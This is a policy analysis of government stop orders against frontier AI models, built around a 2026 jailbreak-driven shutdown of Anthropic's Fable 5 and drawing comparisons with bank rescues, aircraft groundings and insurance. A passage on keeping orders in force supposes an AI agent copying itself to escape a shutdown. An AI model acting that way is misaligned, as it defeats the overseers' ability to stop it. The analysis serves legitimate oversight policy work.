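| British bank takeover, 2008 Act | Either House of Parliament could annul it; a tribunal heard appeals on compensation | Yes | The power lapsed after a year, but takeovers stayed in force |
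| H.R. 9917 | The Secretary, within five days; then the D.C. Circuit | Yes | No date |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary or a hearing officer; then a federal district court, for final orders only | Yes, unless the court pauses a final order | Provisional order: 45 days at most; final order: 90 days, renewable |
| Commerce's letter of June 2026 | No procedure set out; courts on narrow grounds | Yes | No date |

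Every order in the table can remain in force during a challenge, but who has to go to court matters more. A Clean Air Act order expires unless the government sues within 60 days, which protects a company that can't afford a lawsuit. An order under H.R. 9917 continues until the company persuades someone to end it.

The June letter put Anthropic in a similar position, with the added difficulty that the export control law Commerce used exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review. The exemption helps explain why Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, rather than making the easier claim that the decision was arbitrary.

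An early expiry date can also prevent review. Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could consider a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary lifted the provisional order on day 44, a court might never decide whether it had been lawful. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days, so it would have ended within that period. The bill makes an exception for claims that the Act is unconstitutional, but a company that thought officials were punishing it for its opinions would probably have to wait. This is the worst flaw in the review rules, and Congress could fix it by letting courts hear claims of retaliation at any time.

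### Written reasons and secret evidence

Lack of time is a weak reason for officials not to explain an order in writing, since a page of reasons takes less time to write than they spent on the telephone with Anthropic on June 12. A description of a jailbreak could help others to copy it, which is a reason to give the company a full explanation and the public a redacted one. The FRONTIER Act requires roughly this for final orders. It doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so customers might have to rely on the developer to learn why a model had disappeared.

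Reasons are most useful if officials write them before acting. The Pentagon's memo came too late to influence most of its decisions, but it contained a factual claim about access to military systems that Anthropic could disprove. The procurement law that the D.C. Circuit applied also requires officials to state in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". An AI law should require the same statement, because it would make officials consider suspending some accounts before withdrawing a model from everyone.

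Secret evidence is a harder problem. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an informant that foreign hackers are using a jailbreak. Telling the developer might expose the informant, but a developer that doesn't know the accusation can't point out, for example, that the suspected accounts belong to a security company it hired. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" at a hearing, with no exception for classified material. This is generous to developers but might discourage officials from using their best intelligence.

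The Treasury used secret evidence against Al Haramain, a charity whose assets it had frozen. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have reduced the unfairness of this, for example by providing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. Using a cleared lawyer would be practical for Anthropic, which received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. If a developer had no clearance, the reviewing court could appoint a lawyer who already had one.

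### Who should hear a challenge?

Under both House bills, a company would first complain to the Secretary who had issued the order. This is quick, and the Secretary already knows the facts, but few officials want to admit a mistake within days of making it. The FRONTIER Act improves on H.R. 9917 by requiring a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. A hearing officer from outside the department would improve it further.

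The next choice is between an appeals court and a trial court. H.R. 9917 would use an appeals court, which normally works from written records. The FRONTIER Act would use the federal district court in Washington, where engineers could testify about what the model can do. Either bill would send all developers' challenges to the same court, which should prevent conflicting rulings like those on Anthropic. But a single mistaken decision would then govern every developer.

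There is a strong case for leaving an order in force during a challenge, because if an agent is copying itself, suspending the order for one day could make it useless. But a "temporary" order can last a long time. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that the judges agreed the case needed a speedy decision. The court did not rule until late September, and a small developer might not survive that long. The FRONTIER Act requires judges to act quickly and to set a timetable within 10 days, but it sets no deadline for the decision. A fixed deadline, after which the order lapses unless the court extends it, would protect developers better.

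Winning in court may not be enough either, because the agency can replace a blocked order with a similar one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban as too sweeping because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez recounts that the department then withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, since the judge's order had covered only the first ban. The FRONTIER Act partly prevents this by forbidding a second provisional order on similar activity unless the facts are "materially different".

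### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

On March 13, 2019, after two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. China had done so two days earlier and the European regulator one day earlier. The FAA's order took effect immediately, although aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA issued it before anyone had established the cause, which turned out to be flight-control software and the way it interacted with a sensor and the pilots.

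The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the work each aircraft needed before flying again. Boeing had to change the software, and pilots needed new training. The aircraft's return depended on repairing the known fault and did not have to wait for every investigation to finish.

Anthropic had no comparable list on June 12. The conditions for restoring Fable 5 came out of private talks, and some of them, such as working with the government on standards for future models, had little to do with the jailbreak. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would have to state when it would end and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once those conditions were met, and answer a developer's application within 14 days. These rules would make it harder for officials to add unrelated demands while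 a model was offline.

Aviation is an easier case because engineers can test whether new software corrects a particular fault. A classifier that blocks one jailbreak may miss the next, and no developer could prove that its model has no other jailbreaks. A fair condition for ending the order would be that the repair stops the known technique and close variations of it when a government laboratory tests it. Meanwhile, the model could often stay online with the risky ability disabled. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over a driver-assistance feature, the company sent out a software update and the cars stayed on the road.

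The 737 MAX was grounded for 616 days. Under the FRONTIER Act's limits, a shutdown of that length would need a provisional order, a final order and six renewals. Each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time. The Atlantic Council would let orders expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. That goes too far, because an unrepaired model is just as dangerous after 30 days, even if nobody has learned anything new. Officials should have to reassess the danger before renewing an order, but they shouldn't need new evidence.

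A suspended AI model can still be dangerous because it stays on its developer's servers, where someone could steal it or staff could keep using it. The emergency order should therefore specify who may still run the model and how the developer must guard the weights. Parked trains pose a similar risk. In July 2013, an oil train was parked for the night above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Its brakes failed and it rolled into the town, where 47 people died. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on securing parked trains.

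### Reports to Congress and an inquiry afterwards

The FRONTIER Act would require that congressional committees get a copy of each order within three days, while H.R. 9917 sets no deadline for telling Congress. The Atlantic Council proposes a 48-hour deadline for a written finding. Wider circulation increases the risk of leaks, though a classified annex can reduce that risk. An early report would help legislators question officials while an order was still in force, but they could not easily end the order. In Britain in 2008, either House of Parliament could annul a bank takeover. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled out that kind of legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so Congress would normally have to pass a law to end an order, and the President could veto it.

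After an emergency, someone other than the Secretary should investigate. The FRONTIER Act provides only for twice-yearly reports by the Secretary, who is unlikely to draw attention to his or her own errors. GAO would be better, since it could start at once, as it did with TARP. It should examine refusals to act as well as orders, or officials would learn that doing nothing is safer for their careers.

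Fear of an inquiry could still make officials too cautious. American air accident investigators reduce this problem by looking for causes instead of assigning blame, and federal law keeps their reports out of lawsuits for damages. An AI inquiry could follow the same rules, and courts could deal separately with any abuse of power.

### Who pays for a mistaken order?

Anthropic and its customers bore the cost of the June shutdown, and they would probably have struggled to recover it. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If the government only restricts how an owner uses property, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They consider the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action.

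A developer would have a weak claim to compensation for a short shutdown. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property. Courts are also reluctant to require payment when a government acts against a public danger. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court allowed Virginia to have cedar trees cut down to protect apple orchards from disease, without paying for the value of the trees. A developer would have a stronger claim if an order lasted for years and made its model worthless. Most customers would have a weaker claim than the developer because they would have lost a service rather than their own property.

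An owner who proved that an order was illegal still wouldn't be compensated under the ordinary statute on judicial review, which lets courts cancel an unlawful decision but not award damages. Starr's lawsuit over AIG also ended without payment. The warehouse owner in 1908 could at least sue the inspectors for the value of the poultry, and that remedy helped to justify letting officials act first. Officials can still act first, but federal law now protects them from most personal claims and excludes many policy decisions from claims against the government.

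Neither House bill would compensate anyone. One argument for compensation is fairness, since the developer and its customers would bear losses to protect everyone else. Another is that it would give officials a reason to consider costs that don't otherwise appear in their budgets. The main argument against it is that officials worried about the expense might delay an order when hours matter.

Full compensation could also be very expensive. Take again the illustrative five-day shutdowns that cost $500 million each and break even if one threat in 50 is real. Compensating everyone for the other 49 would cost:

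49 × $500 million = $24.5 billion

A cheaper rule would pay only when officials lacked adequate evidence at the time, so reasonable orders that later proved unnecessary would bring no compensation. It could cover direct costs such as refunds and emergency replacements but exclude lost profits, which are much harder to estimate. The developer should qualify unless it hid evidence, and so should its customers, who usually had no part in the fault.

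Congress could raise the money from frontier developers, much as the FDIC charges banks for losses under the systemic risk exception. But if the industry paid for everything, officials would again have little reason to be careful, so the department that issued the order should pay part of the claim from its own budget. An independent valuer could set the amount, as under the 2008 British law. The valuer should assume that customers knew about any flaw that led to the order, because some of them would then have stopped using the model even without the order.

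## Would an emergency power make AI developers less careful?

The bank rescues of 2008 probably encouraged risk-taking, because people who lend to a bank have less reason to care what it does with their money if they expect the government to save it. A stop order should mostly have the opposite effect, since it costs an AI developer revenue. It could still make developers less careful if other people bore much of the harm from an incident, or if a model became too important to switch off. It might also discourage developers from reporting incidents or looking for problems. The evidence on banks is fairly good, but most claims about AI developers rest on reasoning, because a government has forced leading models offline only once.

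### How an expected rescue encourages risk

Lenders normally charge a risky bank more interest than a safe one. If they expect the government to repay them when a bank fails, they can charge both about the same. In a simple case, the extra interest they need is:

extra interest = chance of failure × chance of no rescue × share of the loan lost

Suppose a bank has a 4 percent chance of failing this year, and a failure without a rescue would cost its lenders half their money. Lenders who expect no rescue need 2 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk. If they think the government would be 95 percent likely to rescue the bank, they need only 0.1 points. A bank that doubles its risk therefore pays another 2 points in the first case but only another 0.1 in the second, and its shareholders keep most of the profit if the gamble succeeds.

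GAO raised this concern in its 2010 review of the systemic risk exception. Economists told it that unlimited insurance of business accounts gave large depositors less reason to watch their banks, and that the debt guarantee let large banks borrow on similar terms however risky they were. Even after these guarantees ended, people might expect new ones in every crisis. GAO had only thin evidence from existing studies and interviews with regulators, three economists, a banking analyst and an industry association, so it concluded only that the rescues "may have" created moral hazard.

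In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) used applications to the Capital Purchase Program, the part of TARP that put $205 billion into banks, to compare the behavior of banks that regulators approved with that of similar banks they turned down. They also used data on nearly every American mortgage application from 2006 to 2010 to check whether the approved banks simply had riskier customers, and found no sign that they did.

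| Measure | Change at approved banks, relative to rejected ones |
|---|---|
| Share of applications accepted for mortgages that were large relative to income | +4.9 percentage points |
| Average interest yield on loans | +23.1% |
| Holdings of risky securities | +6.8% |
| Holdings of lower-risk securities | −11.2% |
| Capital as a share of assets | +13.6% |
| Risk of default | +21.4% |

The approved banks looked safer to regulators because they had more capital. But they had moved into riskier loans and securities within the same broad asset classes, and the capital ratios didn't reflect this shift.

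The Treasury did not choose banks at random, and it may have approved some that were heading for trouble anyway. Duchin and Sosyura addressed this partly by using banks' local connections to members of the House finance committees, which might help a bank win approval without directly changing how it lent, and their results held. They also found a similar increase in risk among banks that won approval but never received the money. This suggests that the sign of government protection affected banks' risk-taking more than the cash did.

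According to Esade's *Risky business*, the study excluded the largest banks, so it provides less evidence about them. The article also describes later research by Del Viva and colleagues, covering 1980 to 2014, which likewise found that rescues encouraged risk-taking.

In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) used company accounts and the prices of debt, shares and options to estimate how strongly investors expected the government to rescue the largest banks. According to the American Economic Association's summary of their results for six American banks, *Still too big to fail?* (2025), investors saw about a 5 percent chance before the crisis that the government would let such a bank fail. That rose to around 10 percent after the crisis and later to as much as 20 percent. Investors still thought a rescue very likely, at about 87 percent on average.

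Such a small shift can have a large effect on borrowing costs. In the example above, raising the chance of no rescue from 5 to 13 percent raises the extra interest from 0.1 to 0.26 points, a 160 percent increase. Berndt and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for the banks' risk of insolvency, the debt they sell to professional investors (wholesale debt) became roughly 170 percent more expensive.

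Hett and Schmidt (2017), in *Bank rescues and bailout expectations*, reached a similar conclusion by studying how banks' borrowing costs moved with their share prices. Expectations of rescue peaked after the interventions that followed Lehman's failure, then returned to pre-crisis levels once the Dodd-Frank reforms began. The two studies differ on whether expectations fell below their pre-crisis level, but both suggest that reform can reverse some of the moral hazard a rescue creates.

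### Did saving Bear Stearns mislead Lehman?

According to Brookings' *History credits Lehman Brothers' collapse for the 2008 financial crisis*, the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 convinced investors that the government would save any large firm close to default. Paulson said that summer that firms could not count on help, but in this account, neither the markets nor Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, believed him.

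There is good evidence that some investors thought this way. *A Lesson From Lehman and Bear Stearns* (2013) reports that Michael Luciano, a portfolio manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission he had assumed the government would also save the larger investment banks. An early version of the study by Hett and Schmidt found that market prices already reflected individual firms' risks less closely after Bear's rescue. Fuld testified that buyers had been "sitting on the sidelines waiting for an assisted deal", though he had an obvious interest in blaming others.

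It is much less clear that the rescue made Lehman itself more reckless. Lehman had bought most of its troubled property assets before March. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, its former chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, blamed its failure on top managers' "hubris" and disregard for risk controls. Bear's shareholders had also lost most of their money, so a similar deal would not have appealed to Lehman's executives, who owned many of its shares. Officials were watching Lehman closely by then. Timothy Geithner told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he was "consumed" with finding a way to make its funding safer. The rescue probably made Lehman's lenders complacent and may have encouraged potential buyers to wait, but it did not cause the original losses.

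Within days of Lehman's failure, Bernanke told colleagues that the best way to limit moral hazard was to make clear before a crisis when the government would intervene and on what terms, according to American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows*. Lehman's creditors could judge this only from the Bear Stearns rescue, and AI developers in 2026 have little more than the June order to go on.

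### Does a stop order punish carelessness?

Withdrawing a model costs its developer revenue and gives competitors a chance to win its customers. Herrera and Nolan described the June controls as an existential threat to Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion and which was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with that much to lose has a strong reason to avoid an order.

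But the threat encourages care only if care makes an order less likely. Suppose an order would cost a developer $1 billion. Better safeguards would be worth $60 million to the developer if they cut the chance of an order from 10 percent to 4 percent, but only $10 million if they cut it to 9 percent, in which case the developer may not adopt them.

Developers could easily have concluded from the June order that better safeguards would not help them much. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but Herrera and Nolan cite many security experts who say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way. One official said they singled out Anthropic because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. By that reasoning, a developer would avoid an order by releasing a less capable model, whether or not it is better protected.

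Fear of an order could also make developers too cautious. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions an ordinary defender would ask. A developer that blocks such questions may be less likely to receive an order, but its model becomes less useful for repairing software.

There is a little evidence that developers became more cautious. Anthropic introduced a stricter classifier, and OpenAI limited the release of its next models. Both companies were under direct government pressure at the time, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what developers would do under a settled law.

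### When other people bear the cost

A developer might spend less on its own safeguards if it expected officials to stop a disaster in time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model of two firms choosing between racing ahead and slowing down. In the model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so a higher risk of disaster makes them more willing to slow down without government intervention. By the same logic, firms that expected the government to contain any disaster would have less reason to slow down. A stop order that ended the leading firm's profits could restore some caution. Nobody has tested either effect on real AI developers.

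*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats emergency containment by the state as a cost that a careless firm shifts onto others. Trout briefly examines the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as an example and finds fairly little lasting subsidy. The companies relied on the government's emergency services and money, but seem to have repaid much of the cost.

A stop order can reduce a developer's financial incentive to prevent incidents. Suppose an incident would do $2 billion of damage, and the developer would have to pay for all of it. A stop order halves the damage but costs the developer $300 million in revenue and its customers $500 million. The incident now costs the developer $1.3 billion instead of $2 billion, so the developer will spend less on prevention. Some of that reduction is reasonable, because the order has made incidents less harmful. But the total loss is $1.8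 billion, and the developer has no financial reason to prevent the $500 million its customers lose.

Charging the developer for its customers' losses and the cost of the government's response would close that gap. The developer should pay only if its carelessness or concealment contributed to the incident. Otherwise, a careful company could have to pay for an official's mistake.

Immunity needs similar limits. A developer or cloud company that obeys an order should not have to fear lawsuits from the customers it cuts off, because that fear could delay a shutdown. But it should remain liable for harm caused by the model itself. Otherwise, a developer could be careless before an incident and escape the consequences by cooperating promptly afterwards.

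Compensating a developer for lost revenue would also weaken the deterrent. Compensating customers creates a smaller version of the same problem, since a hospital that expects full compensation has less reason to keep a backup. Making customers bear a small part of the loss, as an insurance deductible does, would preserve some of that incentive.

### Models too important to switch off

Trout argues that the expectation of government support would make AI developers less careful under two conditions. The possible disaster must be large enough to bring an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry too important to let it collapse. He thinks the second is becoming more likely, as administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as vital to national security and the economy. Support could include cheap loans or government contracts. But he notes that a serious accident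 might provoke a public backlash, which would make generous support less likely.

A developer could also benefit from being hard to switch off, even if it never received public money. In the earlier illustration, stopping a model for five days cost $100 million a day and could avert half of a $50 billion harm, so officials needed only a 2 percent probability that the threat was real. If customers depended on the model so heavily that each day cost $1 billion, the required probability would be:

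($1 billion × 5) ÷ (0.5 × $50 billion) = 20 percent

The developer can therefore make an order less likely by making its customers unable to cope without the model. In 2009 remarks quoted by GAO, Bernanke warned that the belief that some banks are too big to fail gives firms an artificial reason to grow. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to make its model hard to replace. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a weak test of this idea, because the model had been on sale for only three days and most customers could use another one.

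Requiring critical customers to keep a working backup would reduce this advantage. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia, makes a related argument about banks. She proposes a standing power to guarantee almost any financial claim during a panic. She admits that it could encourage risk-taking, but thinks the Fed might have let Bear Stearns fail if the government had had a way to calm the rest of the market. Similarly, officials will find it easier to stop a model if they can move hospitals to another one within hours.

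### Would developers report their own incidents?

The nuclear industry offers one example of companies hiding bad news to protect themselves. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner sued its manufacturer. According to Trout, damaging information about both companies began to emerge, and other nuclear plant owners pressed the two companies to settle because they feared that a scandal at one company would hurt all of them. AI developers would have a similar reason to keep quiet if one company's report could bring orders against several.

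The June order may also have discouraged testers from reporting flaws. After Amazon's warning led to the shutdown, an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". This doesn't show that anyone has since hidden a flaw, and OpenAI published an account of its own mistakes in August.

Suppose that reporting an incident brings a 20 percent chance of an order that would cost the company $500 million. The expected cost of reporting is $100 million. If the company hides the incident, officials have a 10 percent chance of discovering it, and they will then certainly issue the order. The fine (F) that would make hiding just as costly is:

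10% × ($500 million + F) = 20% × $500 million, so F = $500 million

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the highest fine for an ordinary violation is $2 million a day, so it would take 250 days to reach $500 million. Giving developers credit for prompt reporting could work better. If it cut the chance of an order to 5 percent, reporting an incident would cost $25 million on average, while hiding it would cost $50 million even without a fine.

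Officials can't promise never to issue an order to a company that reports a danger, because the danger may be real. They could promise to reduce the company's fines and, where it is safe to wait, give it time to make repairs. Concealment should still carry a heavy penalty, especially if it leaves other companies exposed to an attack.

Penalties and credit do little to stop a developer from avoiding tests that might reveal problems. Duchin and Sosyura cite a 1986 analysis by Kanatas, which showed that banks have an incentive to look safe during examinations and take more risk between them. A developer could similarly pass the required tests and avoid others that might give officials a reason to act. The law should therefore impose duties on developers before release, such as letting outside testers choose some of the tests and keeping all the results. Testing should continue after release,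 because users may find abilities that the first tests missed.

### The incentives of officials and rivals

An official who stops a safe model leaves most of the losses to other people, but one who lets a dangerous model keep running may have to explain why people died. During an emergency, that difference in blame encourages officials to act too readily. In calmer times they may be too slow. Bank supervisors, for example, noticed problems at Silicon Valley Bank years before it failed but were slow to act. Officials might also hesitate to stop a model that supports much of the economy. If so, they would act too quickly against new models and too late against established ones, although one order in June is too little evidence to confirm this.

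In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Graham Steele suggests requiring the Treasury Secretary to submit a resignation on a fixed date after an emergency guarantee power expires. The President could refuse it, but would have to defend that choice publicly. This would make a Secretary think carefully before using the power. But if the same rule applied to AI stop orders, it would penalise officials for acting and not for doing nothing. An inquiry that also covered refusals to issue an order would avoid this problem.

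Competitors can gain from raising an alarm, and Axios did not name the other companies that called officials before the June order. Amazon's interests were mixed, but it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which makes its warning more credible because a shutdown could hurt that investment. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. The order, however, covered only Anthropic's models.

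When someone reports a rival, officials should ask for the evidence and any financial interest in writing. The law could punish knowingly false reports but protect honest mistakes, so that researchers don't need a lawyer before they report a concern. Even honest use of the power may favour large companies, because a start-up with one product is less likely to survive an 18-day shutdown.

### Making developers pay before an accident

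Financial remedies may work better if developers start paying before anything goes wrong. Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together. The insurer could inspect each company and charge more to those with poor safeguards. The developers would also have a reason to watch one another, since they would share the losses.

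Trout's evidence comes mainly from nuclear power. Since 1975, American plant owners have had to share the cost of a large accident at any one plant, but they pay only after the accident. They did not create an effective organisation to police themselves until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums to a mutual insurer in advance. That organisation now inspects plants, and its findings affect the owners' premiums. Trout credits the advance payments with some of the change, but the shock of the accident may have mattered more. Commercial insurers had covered plant owners before the accident and did not prevent it.

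Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in this remedy, although the company did not fund the research. He estimates that commercial insurance could cover at most about $20 billion, which would leave the largest disasters partly uninsured. Charging developers for the government's support beyond that limit would be difficult, because governments struggle to price rare disasters. The American programmes for nuclear and terrorism risks charge roughly flat rates, which raise money but don't reward companies for being careful.

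Closer supervision could provide some of the incentive that a flat charge lacks. Steele wants any company that uses an emergency guarantee to face tougher regulation automatically. He notes that after a money market fund failed to repay customers in full in 2008, the council of financial regulators took more than four years to propose reforms. An AI law could likewise require extra inspections after a stop order if the developer's failure had caused the danger. The inspections should be lighter for a company that reported the problem itself, or companies would have another reason to hide problems.
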